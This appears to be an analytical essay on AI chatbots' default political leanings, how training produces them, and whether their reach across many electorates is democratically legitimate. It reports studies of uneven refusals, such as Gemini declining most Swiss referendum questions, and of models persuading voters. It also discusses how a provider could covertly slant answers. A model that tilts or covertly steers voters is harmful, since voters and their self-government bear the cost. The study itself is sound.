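# One AI model's political leanings in many countries' elections: is the influence democratically legitimate?

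## How a chatbot's political defaults arise and reach voters in many countries

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Since late 2022, companies have offered these models to the public as chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask them about many subjects, including elections. Each company serves much the same model everywhere, so a few firms now help to answer political questions for voters in many countries. Whether that influence is compatible with democratic self-government is an open question. The answer depends partly on how the models work, and especially on which of their political leanings the companies chose and which they did not.

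Suppose voters in Germany, Brazil and the United States each tell the same chatbot their views on taxes, immigration and climate, then ask, "Which party fits my views?" None of them has asked for a left-wing or right-wing answer, but the reply can still tilt in several ways. The chatbot may name a party outright. It may frame the German voter's views on climate as a matter of cost or as a duty to later generations, and each framing makes different parties look sensible. If it lists Brazil's many parties, one has to come first. It may compare Democrats and Republicans for the American voter without mentioning Libertarians or Greens. It may also decline to answer. A model's *political default* is the stance, framing, order of mention, omissions and refusals in its responses to political questions when nobody has told it which side to take. A *leaning* is a measured tendency of the model's answers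 to agree more with some parties or positions than with others.

Training can change how a model frames a political issue. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the opening words "Medicare for All would" to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One was the raw version, and Meta had trained the other to behave as an assistant. The raw version continued with "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant version described a proposed reform that would extend health coverage to all citizens. The second reply is far more even-handed, but it is also a default, because Meta's training replaced the tone of a campaign speech with that of a policy briefing.

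Refusals can be just as uneven. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro short German summaries of Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no. The model refused 98% of the time. Barmettler also cites earlier work by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Bard, Google's previous chatbot, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19% when asked in English.

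### From training text to answer

A chatbot's *provider* is the company that trains the model or offers it to the public and sets its defaults. Those defaults start to form in *pre-training*, when the provider collects terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions.

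Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three models whose developers publish it. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side, and among those there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the collection. The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from seven European countries. In OLMo 3, the only model with a complete public record, the base version's leanings on eight policy issues already correlated with those of its training text at about 0.9. This is what one would expect if models acquire political leanings from their training text, but eight issues is a small sample, all the text was English, and a correlation does not prove that the text caused the leaning.

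The provider then trains the base model to behave like an assistant, using many examples of a request paired with a good reply. This stage is called *instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) isolated its effect. The researchers tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular public datasets, stopping at intervals to ask 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Stances shifted quickly and early in training. On immigration, the shift depended on the dataset. When the researchers tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. When they tuned the same base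 model on the other dataset, Alpaca, that probability barely changed and the probability of a pro-immigration answer rose by 0.15.

The next stage is *preference training*, in which people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, or another model does so from written principles. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Early research attributed much of the models' political leaning to this stage. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. According to Barmettler's summary, they found that human feedback had shifted the models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income groups. Bhatia and colleagues, however, found that standard preference data rarely overturned the stances that instruction tuning had set, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed almost the same values. With one training method,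 the probability of a supportive answer on climate change still rose by 0.27. Preference training also reshaped the model when the researchers built pairs that differed sharply in values.

How far does a tilt in the data carry through? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, answered this with a controlled experiment on the survey questions that Santurkar's group had assembled. For American party politics they kept 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They then mixed training sets in which a share *p* of the examples carried one party's majority answer and the rest the other's, in steps of 10%. Their measure is an agreement score:

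agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model matches the first party's majority and the second party's. A model that mirrored a 70–30 mixture would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, the models scored further from the midpoint than their data did in all five sequences of training methods, which means they exaggerated the majority in the data. They also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions not covered in training. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but their answers still followed the majority in the data.

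Real tuning data can be more politically lopsided than the web, even if the company doesn't intend it. Ceron and colleagues counted about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning set, and between four and five for every one in its preference set.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes more to a model's political leaning. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 older models and found that the instruction-tuned ones generally leaned further left than the base models. But base models often ramble or ignore the question, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that this noise could hide an existing leaning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, partly avoided this problem by making the base and finished versions of seven models choose which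 side had acted more justifiably in disputes between countries. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After Alibaba's further training, its Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to one, and six of the seven companies' models moved in the direction one would guess from where the developer is based. With only seven models, however, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight, and favouring a country is different from favouring a party. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model may have a preference their test doesn't detect.

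The evidence best fits the view that pre-training supplies the political material and often a direction, while later training largely determines how much of it a user sees. Tam's study of Llama's internal activity also supports this view. Tam found a pattern in that activity that separates Republican from Democratic congressional tweets. Assistant training narrowed the range of scores along that pattern more than fourfold, and the replies became balanced lists of arguments, but the pattern remained. Tam argues that a model could become partisan again if it guessed a user's party and catered to it.

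Three more layers lie on top of the training stages. One is the provider's published rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the model's best guess when neither the user nor the software developer has stated a preference. Objectivity is among the firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction may override. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules. Anthropic has a comparable document, called a constitution, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

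A chatbot's political defaults also depend on its *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewards Claude in training for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and repeats the instruction in the system prompt of every conversation on its website. The aim is close to *symmetric treatment*, a version of neutrality in which mirror-image requests from opposing sides get answers of equal quality and willingness. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its approach while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, but this promise does not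 cover accidental slant or products that other firms build on its models.

*Web search* comes last. A model's training data stops at some date, so for recent news the chatbot looks up pages and writes its answer from them. Anthropic tested its models with more than 600 prompts about the 2026 American midterms, and two recent versions searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. A provider can also arrange particular sources. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI made agreements to draw on Democracy Works for American voting procedures and on the Associated Press for results in the United States and Brazil. Anthropic planned election banners for the same two countries, and later for others. Our German voter would therefore be using the same chatbot with fewer of these local sources and banners.

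A provider chooses only part of a chatbot's political defaults. It writes the rules and the system prompt, and it decides when the chatbot searches and which partners to favour. It also selects the tuning data and the instructions for raters, but it may borrow both, and borrowed data can carry someone else's politics. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, think the WildChat conversations made models neutral because the older OpenAI model in them tended to hedge. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's political preferences even when that output contains no explicit opinion questions. Providers mostly inherit the political make-up of the web. They filter what they collect, but the differently filtered collections that Ceron and colleagues compared leaned in almost the same political direction. Providers also do not control what news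 sites publish in the week before a vote.

Inheritance from earlier training only partly excuses a model's political leaning, because later training can counteract it, but does not always do so. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a second round of instruction tuning on balanced examples brought a partisan model back to the middle, but one common form of preference training on the same examples left it close to where it had started.

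### Default influence and voting advice

*Directed persuasion* is a change in users' views caused by a model that somebody instructed to argue for a side, as when a campaign sets up a chatbot to win over undecided voters. *Default influence* is a change caused by a model's political default, with no instruction to persuade. Providers' election rules mainly address directed persuasion. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, for example, prohibits using the company's products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate or party. Such a ban doesn't cover the answers given to the three voters who asked which party fits their views, since no campaign is involved.

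Software was giving voters advice before chatbots existed. A *voting advice application* is a website that matches a voter's answers to party positions by a published method. Examples are StemWijzer in the Netherlands, Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and Smartvote in Switzerland. According to Barmettler, Smartvote has run since 2003 and gave 2.1 million recommendations in 2023. Its questionnaire for that year's parliamentary election asked 75 questions, including whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Candidates fill in the same questionnaire. Most questions offer four answers, worth 100 points for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no.

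A match is then a matter of arithmetic. Barmettler's research uses its own score on this scale, which shows the principle:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

Suppose a voter answers "yes" to the minimum wage and "no" to a second proposal, while a party answers "rather yes" and "yes". The differences are 25 and 100 points. Their squares, 625 and 10,000, average 5,312.5, which gives an agreement of about 47 out of 100. Doing this for every party over the whole questionnaire and sorting the results gives the voter a ranking that anyone with the same answers can reproduce.

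A chatbot has no such fixed procedure for answering "Which party fits my views?" The model selects which of the voter's remarks to count, draws on its training or looks up what the parties stand for, and writes a judgement that the voter has no published formula to check. Small things can change the result. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had popular models fill in the Wahl-O-Mat themselves and found that the language of the conversation affected which parties they matched. The study tested the models' own answers, not the advice they give voters.

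### How many people the defaults reach

The best user figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large online services to publish them. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI declared about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search, the part of the chatbot that looks things up online, for the six months to 31 March 2026. The figure was 41.3 million a year earlier and 11.2 million six months before that, according to Search Engine Land. The newest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. If each user were a different person, that would be about two in five EU residents.

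OpenAI says it calculates the average only to comply with the Act. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without its search features, and it includes people whose searches had nothing to do with politics. It is still about four times the 45 million monthly users at which a search service can become a *very large online search engine*, the category with the heaviest duties under the Act. In 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot in that category, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

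Figures from outside Europe are rougher and older. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI report that placed Brazil among the top three countries for weekly use of ChatGPT, with around 140 million messages a day. The paper also says that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users worldwide by mid-2025, around a tenth of all adults.

Numbers like these are why a small leaning matters politically. A slanted German newspaper competes with other German newspapers and has almost no readers in São Paulo. But when OpenAI retrains its model or rewrites a line of its system prompt, the change can reach Germany, Brazil and the United States on the same day. *Correlated influence* is influence that pushes many people or countries the same way because it comes from one source.

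### Democratic legitimacy

Power has *democratic legitimacy* when the people subject to it have authorised it, or can control and contest it, as equals. A parliament gets its legitimacy from elections, and a court can have legitimacy because citizens can appeal its rulings and their representatives can change the law. A related and more demanding ideal is *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot control.

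Voters in Germany, Brazil and the United States never authorised OpenAI or Anthropic to shape how they see their parties, but they never authorised their newspaper editors to do so either, and few people think that a free press wrongs its readers by having opinions. Does a provider wrong these voters when a political default it has set or left in place influences them? If so, does it owe them neutral answers, an open account of its defaults, or defaults that follow rules made in each voter's own country?

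## The case that one provider's influence over many electorates is illegitimate

Critics who think a provider wrongs these voters can appeal to political equality, to freedom from other people's power, to a people's right to govern itself, or to the danger of relying on one source. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and evidence that weakens one may not weaken the others.

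Suppose 20% of a country's voters consult the same chatbot about an election, and its leaning makes 2% of them switch from party B to party A. That is 0.4% of the electorate (0.2 × 0.02), or 200,000 people in an electorate of 50 million. Party B loses 0.4 points and party A gains 0.4, so the margin moves by 0.8 points, enough to turn a 50.3% to 49.7% win for B into a 50.1% to 49.9% win for A. These figures are invented, and a real chatbot's default leaning may move far fewer people.

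### Political equality

Democracies give each adult one vote, partly so that nobody has more say than anybody else. The argument from political equality extends this idea from votes to influence:

- Everyone who lives under a state's power should have the same opportunity to influence how officials use it.
- The people who set a chatbot's political defaults have far more opportunity than any ordinary voter.
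- Nothing about their position justifies the difference.
- So their influence is incompatible with political equality.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that each person should have "as much opportunity as any other individual for informed, autonomous influence" over how officials use their power (quoted in Pettit 2026, *Domination and Subordination*). His reason is that a voter with this opportunity cannot point to anybody whose greater influence makes her that person's inferior. Someone who could campaign but prefers to stay at home has no complaint, because the principle only requires equal opportunity. But no amount of campaigning would give an ordinary voter the reach of the people who write ChatGPT's system prompt.

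Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A voter can close a chatbot whenever she likes, but that only protects her from the answers it gives her. If it persuades 200,000 other people to switch parties, she still has to live under the government they elect.

Kolodny also holds that only human beings can rank above or below one another, which seems to rule out a company as anyone's superior. He deals with the same difficulty for the state by looking at the officials who act in its name, and a critic can likewise look at the people who run a company. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, a philosophical study of power exercised through algorithms, notes that a person's relations with a company or a bot are ultimately relations with other people, such as those who steer the company.

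A harder problem is that voters may not notice a model's leaning. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, one party's greater power makes the other an inferior only if the people involved register it, as when the weaker party fears it or feels grateful that the stronger party holds back. An unnoticed leaning would then make nobody an inferior. This result is awkward because hidden influence seems worse than open influence.

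Dworkin rejects the premise of equal influence in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990). He separates a citizen's *impact*, the difference she makes by her own vote, from her *influence*, which includes the difference she makes by leading others to vote as she does. He considers equal impact too weak an ideal, because a poor man and a newspaper owner have the same impact when each has one vote. But he sees nothing wrong with unequal influence in a society that has distributed wealth fairly, where some people have more influence because they have studied hard and others come to them for advice. He argues that a Rockefeller's political influence is wrong because it comes from an unjust share of wealth.

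Dworkin's point applies well to chatbots, because people consult them largely for their apparent knowledge, much as they would consult his well-read citizen. A critic who accepts his view has to show that a provider's influence has an unjust source, such as a monopoly or an unfair concentration of capital. The critic may be able to show this, but the objection would then be about markets and only indirectly about political defaults.

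A critic who instead keeps equal influence as the ideal can object even if the influence is unintended and small. Engineers who accidentally move 2,000 votes have still had far more influence than any voter. But the same objection applies to the owner of a global newspaper and to a popular columnist. Kolodny accepts that equal informal influence may demand too much and that pursuing it could compromise free expression. His formal standard for elections is much weaker, requiring only that every vote would have the same chance of deciding the result if all patterns of other votes were equally likely. A chatbot's political leaning does not affect that kind of equality.

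### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is a leading defender of the republican idea of freedom, which he traces to ancient Rome. A Roman slave with a kind master could do much as he pleased, but only for as long as the master allowed it. Pettit concludes that a person can be unfree without anyone actually getting in her way. Applied to chatbots, the argument is:

- People are unfree in an important choice when somebody else can interfere in it at will, even if that person never does.
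- Misrepresenting the options is a way of interfering.
- A provider can change how its chatbot represents the parties to millions of voters, who have no control over the change.
- So the provider dominates those voters, however mild its present defaults are.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire workers for speaking for or against the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers can speak freely only because the employer permits it. A provider that currently trains its chatbot to treat all parties evenly resembles this employer, because voters get even-handed answers for as long as the provider wants to give them.

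The argument requires only that the provider be able to misrepresent a party, whether or not it has done so. Pettit counts both deception and the manipulation of someone's understanding as interference. An honest answer that happens to list one party first would hardly count. But a provider that can adjust framing, omissions and refusals across a whole country can also interfere in Pettit's sense, and its users would have trouble telling when it had.

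Pettit holds that those with dominating power must know they have it, so a leaning that a model absorbed from the web, and that nobody at the company has noticed, is not itself an exercise of domination. But the provider does know that it can rewrite a system prompt or retrain a model. Pettit also distinguishes an agent that can interfere now from one that might acquire the means later. A company whose chatbot already answers millions of voters can interfere now, while a start-up with a few hundred users might one day dominate an electorate, which is a reason to watch it.

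Much then depends on whether the provider can act *at will*. Pettit accepts that social norms and the fear of losing face can be enough, without complete legal protection against every possible interference, provided that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Providers face such checks, since users can leave, journalists can test the chatbot and a crude slant would cause a scandal. These checks work less well against a subtle slant, because each user sees only her own conversations and a reply that leaves out a party's best argument looks much like any other reply.

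Like an AI provider, a newspaper proprietor can order a slant, but all the paper's readers get the same page, which rivals can quote and criticise the next morning. The argument therefore does not automatically apply to a global newspaper with strong competitors, though it would apply to a proprietor who owned all the papers in a country and answered to nobody.

Lazar's account supports the comparison. He counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as *algorithmic intermediaries*, computer systems that connect people and actively shape what passes between them. Unlike a printed page, these systems can respond to each person during the exchange. Lazar thinks people can exercise this power properly if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. A provider that aims for even-handed answers has a good case that its ends are justified, but a much weaker one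 on procedures and authority, because no German or Brazilian institution helped choose its rules.

Under Pettit's test for a legitimate state, citizens who lose a political decision, such as where to build a prison, should have good reason to see the result as tough luck, and not necessarily as a sign of the authorities' ill will. Elections, courts and public protest can give them that reason when citizens share control of the state equally. A supporter of a small Brazilian party who thinks a chatbot treats the party unfairly has no comparable assurance. She may be wrong about the company's motives, but she can't vote on its rules or appeal to a court within the company.

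On this view, a voter can have a complaint even if nobody at the company is to blame. Pettit argues that when the law leaves people exposed to domination, their complaint may be against the state that could have protected them. The German voter's complaint would then be first against German and European legislators.

### Collective self-determination

Equality and freedom matter to voters everywhere, but people in Germany and Brazil may have a further complaint, because the companies that set these defaults are foreign:

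- A people governs itself when its own members decide its elections, on judgements they have formed for themselves.
- Outsiders who change the result take part of that decision out of the members' hands.
- A foreign provider's defaults can change the result.
- So those defaults can violate a people's right to govern itself.

Dworkin compares a democracy to an orchestra, whose musicians succeed or fail together although each plays a separate part. In a healthy democracy, he argues, citizens share responsibility for what their country does, but each decides for herself what is right. Many Germans born after the Second World War, for example, feel responsible for what Germany did before and during it. Dworkin was writing about constitutional courts, not foreign interference, but his account suggests that an outsider's part in an election is troubling because voters will have to answer for a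 result that somebody outside their community helped to produce.

Swiss governments rest on negotiation among several parties. Barmettler describes a chatbot that people consult on politics as an "invisible coalition partner", an unelected participant in that negotiation.

However, foreign origin alone cannot make influence wrongful. *The Economist*, a London weekly, endorses candidates in American presidential elections, and few Americans regard this as interference. On Dworkin's account they needn't, because people can form their own judgement without forming it "wholly in private". An American who reads a British editorial and agrees with it has still made up her own mind.

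People usually object to foreign interference for more than its origin, often because it involves coercion or deceit. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention in another state's political choices. Before the American election of 2016, Russian operatives posed as American activists on social media, deceiving voters about who was addressing them. Both cases also involved a deliberate attempt to shape another country's politics.

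An unintended leaning has none of these features. ChatGPT threatens nobody, and its users know that it is a company's product. Much of its leaning may come from training text that the company did not select for its politics. So the leaning is not electoral interference in the usual sense, and calling it that blurs the difference between an accident and a deliberate campaign. People in other countries can still ask the company to correct it, as they could ask a foreign factory to stop smoke from drifting over the border, but they have no reason to think they are being attacked.

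Suppose a provider tests its chatbot before a German election, finds that the chatbot favours one party, and could easily correct this but does nothing. The provider still hasn't set out to help that party, but it can no longer call the leaning an accident, because it knew about the leaning and left it in place.

A provider may also change its defaults in response to politics at home. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites a 2025 American executive order on "Preventing Woke AI" as one source of legal pressure over political bias. If a company adjusts its model to satisfy the American government and serves the same model abroad, Germans get defaults shaped by American politics. Even if the adjustment makes the answers fairer, German voters had no part in it. This is the strongest case for applying self-determination to chatbots, and it concerns deliberate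 changes more than inherited leanings.

The argument also has an odd gap, because it gives a German voter grounds to object to an American company's chatbot but gives none to an American voter, who may receive the same answer with the same leaning.

### Correlated influence

Farmers who all plant the same crop risk losing everything to a single disease. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for the similar situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The political version of the worry is:

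- Mistakes from independent sources partly cancel out, while mistakes from a shared source add up.
- Democracies are safer when influences on their voters partly cancel out.
- When people turn from many sources to one provider's chatbot, they replace independent influences with a shared one.
- So a leaning that would be tolerable in one source among many can be objectionable in a source that everybody uses.

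The mathematical work behind this argument began with hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators.

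A committee with two posts to fill helps explain this apparent paradox. It can hire the top two names on today's list, or it can hire the first today and rank the remaining candidates again tomorrow. If today's list overrated the second candidate, the new ranking may correct the mistake. Two firms with the same algorithm share a single ranking, so they don't get that chance.

This theorem does not apply directly to elections, because voters do not compete to hire parties, but independent errors are still valuable. Suppose that the invented example has five countries of equal size, and that a chatbot moves the margin by 0.8 points in each. Each model is equally likely to push towards either side, and for simplicity the sides are left and right in every country.

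With five independent models, the chance that all five countries move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. With one shared model it is 1. The average shift across the five countries also behaves differently. Its typical size, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation, is

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

where *s* is the shift in a single country, *n* is the number of countries and *ρ* is the correlation between any two models' leanings. For five independent models *ρ* is 0, and the result is *s*/√5, about 0.45 of the single-country shift, or 0.36 points. For one shared model *ρ* is 1 and the whole 0.8 points remains.

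The shared model does not make any single country worse off than five independent models would. Either way, each election faces a 0.8-point push that is equally likely to go in either direction, so a Brazilian who cares only about Brazil has no reason to prefer independent models. The pushes from independent models can cancel out across countries, which matters where countries decide things together, as national governments do in the European Union. There, a shared leaning that helps the same side in many elections can also change the common policy.

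Reliance on a single model matters even more within one country. If five independent models each served a fifth of Germany's chatbot users, the effects of their leanings on the vote would partly cancel, and the typical shift in the German margin would fall from 0.8 to 0.36 points. The argument is therefore stronger against one model serving much of a single electorate than against one model serving many countries.

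Having several companies does not guarantee independence either. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture to systems that merely share components, such as training data. They measured how often every system fails the same person and divided this by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the invented example, the chance that all five countries move towards the right is 1/2 with a shared model and 1/32 with independent ones, so the same kind of ratio is 16.

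In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems fail in more similar ways. Building several systems on the same large model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Rival chatbots trained on much the same web text may therefore lean the same way, though later training could make them differ. On the Smartvote questionnaire, at least, Barmettler found that all 66 models fell within a narrow part of the Swiss political spectrum.

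Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that most objections to monoculture fail or are at least not decisive. One of their arguments is that firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without work but not how many people are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion about overall welfare in its own model of hiring. Elections have no such limit, because one leaning can help the same side in five countries, just as every jury can honour the same actor in Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards.

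Their doubts about independence are more damaging. Human judges share biases too, and so do newspapers, many of which print stories from the same few news agencies. The realistic alternative to one chatbot is therefore a set of sources that already partly agree. If their correlation were 0.5, moving from one model to five would reduce the typical average shift in the five-country example from 0.80 points to only 0.62, rather than to the 0.36 expected if they were independent. A single system may also be easier to inspect, since a researcher who finds a leaning in it has found the problem in every country at once.

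Hedden and Raghavan take seriously the objection that people who share all their information may stop exploring too soon. They model a long series of people choosing between two options of unknown value, each picking whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can lead them all to avoid the better option permanently. Separate groups with separate records are more likely to find it over a long enough period. Democracies can likewise learn from one another's policies, and they would learn less if the same chatbot steered all their voters away from the same untried idea. But Hedden and Raghavan add that a little variety is enough to keep people exploring. In the invented example, 80% of voters never ask the chatbot, so there should be plenty of variety.

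When one AI model leans the same way in many countries' elections, its influence can matter even if the leaning is modest and nobody intended it. The same objection would apply to a global newspaper that a fifth of every electorate read, and to a news agency whose reports filled most countries' papers. The critic can accept this, since a dominant news agency with a persistent slant would also worry many people.

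### If the measured effect is small

Suppose research shows that default leanings hardly move votes, and that 0.1% of the chatbot's users in the invented example switch parties instead of 2%. In an electorate of 50 million, 10,000 people would change their vote, and the margin would move by 0.04 percentage points.

The self-determination argument is then much weaker, because an unintended push of this size would rarely change a result. The correlation argument is weaker too, because a shared source stops small shifts from cancelling out but doesn't make any of them larger. The average across five countries cannot exceed 0.04 points. The equality argument still holds arithmetically, since 10,000 votes is far more than one. But at that level a provider has no more influence than many columnists and celebrities, and a principle that rules out all of them is hard to accept.

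The non-domination argument holds up best because it concerns what a provider could do rather than what its model does by default. Hewitt and colleagues found that ordinary policy discussions with six models changed people's views, but modestly compared with earlier research in which models were instructed to persuade. A provider whose model has a small effect by default could therefore still have the power to produce a larger one.

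A provider would have little power to dominate anyone if it could not move many votes even by trying, or if outsiders would quickly catch the attempt. The argument thus depends on how persuasive a deliberately slanted chatbot could be and how long the slant could stay hidden. A study of present leanings measures neither. Perfectly neutral answers would not remove the complaint either, because the company could change them tomorrow. Voters would need some check on its ability to do so.

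## The case that this is ordinary speech which democracies can absorb

Defenders of the providers reply that voters can already check a chatbot's influence by disbelieving it, asking another one or reading a newspaper. People have always learned about politics from slanted sources, and on this view a chatbot with a mild leaning is one more. Defenders can accept every measurement of that leaning and still think a free society should leave adults to deal with it. They also claim that voters know more with chatbots than they would without them.

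### Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines

In 1992 the British newspaper *The Sun* boasted on its front page that it had won the general election for the Conservatives. Foreign sources have a long history too. During the Cold War the American government paid for Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to Poland, Czechoslovakia and other communist countries. Their governments jammed the signal, and few people today think the broadcasts wronged listeners more than the jamming did. For more than twenty years, Google has decided which pages voters see first when they look up a candidate. *Polistemics* (2026), a proposed test of how models handle election questions, describes chatbots as taking over this mediating role from news media and search engines.

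Democracies have not treated these media alike, however. Britain lets newspapers campaign for parties but requires broadcasters to be impartial. The US Supreme Court accepted balance rules for broadcasters in 1969 because frequencies were scarce. Five years later it struck down a Florida law giving candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. Democracies also limit which foreign broadcasters they tolerate. In 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state channels RT and Sputnik. The comparison therefore helps the defender only if chatbots are more like newspapers than like television in 1969. She can point out that nobody needs a scarce frequency to offer a chatbot, but her critic can answer that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model.

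Chatbots also differ from older media because their conversations are private, so rival parties can't see and answer them as they can a newspaper page. Conversation may be more persuasive too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), two OpenAI models told to persuade British adults were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed written message. This indicates what conversation can do when a model is trying to persuade, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of a default political leaning.

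Defenders answer that political talk has mostly been private. A canvasser on the doorstep or a colleague at lunch gives the other side no chance to reply, and nobody thinks democracy requires one. A chatbot is also easier to check than a canvasser, since a journalist or a party can ask it the same question a thousand times and publish the results. This argument works well for stock questions, such as what the German Social Democrats want to do about rents, but less well for long conversations, where the reply depends on what the voter has already told the chatbot about herself. Canvassers also differ from one another, while millions of people may be talking to the same model.

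### Choosing a source and leaving it

Adults who dislike a chatbot's politics can switch to another in a minute, usually without paying. At least one provider markets to these users. Elon Musk describes Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, as the answer to "woke" alternatives such as ChatGPT, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Public embarrassment can also push a provider to fix its product. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis, and the company paused the feature within weeks of the first complaints, with no regulator involved.

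Grok is an awkward example for defenders of this view, though. KUNC also cites a New York Times report that Musk had repeatedly and publicly intervened to adjust the model for users who wanted more right-wing answers. A voter who switches from ChatGPT to Grok therefore trades one company's defaults for another owner's. She does have a choice, which critics of domination sometimes overlook, but it matters little if most of the alternatives lean the same way.

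Being able to switch chatbots also does little to protect voters who see no reason to switch. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 adults taken just after the British general election of July 2024. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 62% thought the chatbots were politically neutral, and the rest were split fairly evenly over whether they leaned left or right. Readers of the *Daily Telegraph* know that it is a conservative paper and can discount what it prints. Chatbot users who disagree about the direction of a slant can't all be discounting correctly, unless they use chatbots with opposite leanings.

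*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning gave people some protection against a model that tried to change their minds, compared with no warning. A defender may therefore think a short warning is enough, since it takes little effort and leaves everyone free to speak. But somebody has to give the warning, and a provider has an obvious reason not to advertise its own model's slant. A defender who relies on warnings is therefore close to accepting that providers have a duty to disclose that slant.

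### The rights of listeners and speakers

American lawyers have developed the free-speech argument furthest, under the First Amendment. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) starts from the rights of listeners, citing the 1965 Supreme Court case of Corliss Lamont, who wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the postal service withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Court struck that requirement down. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, whatever its source, and to judge it for themselves.

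This argument doesn't depend on a chatbot having rights of its own. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who died more than 2,000 years ago and has no First Amendment rights, although an American has a right to read him. The other two panellists, from civil liberties and privacy groups, also accepted that speech interests are at stake. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center added that many of the things developers do to build a chatbot are not expressive.

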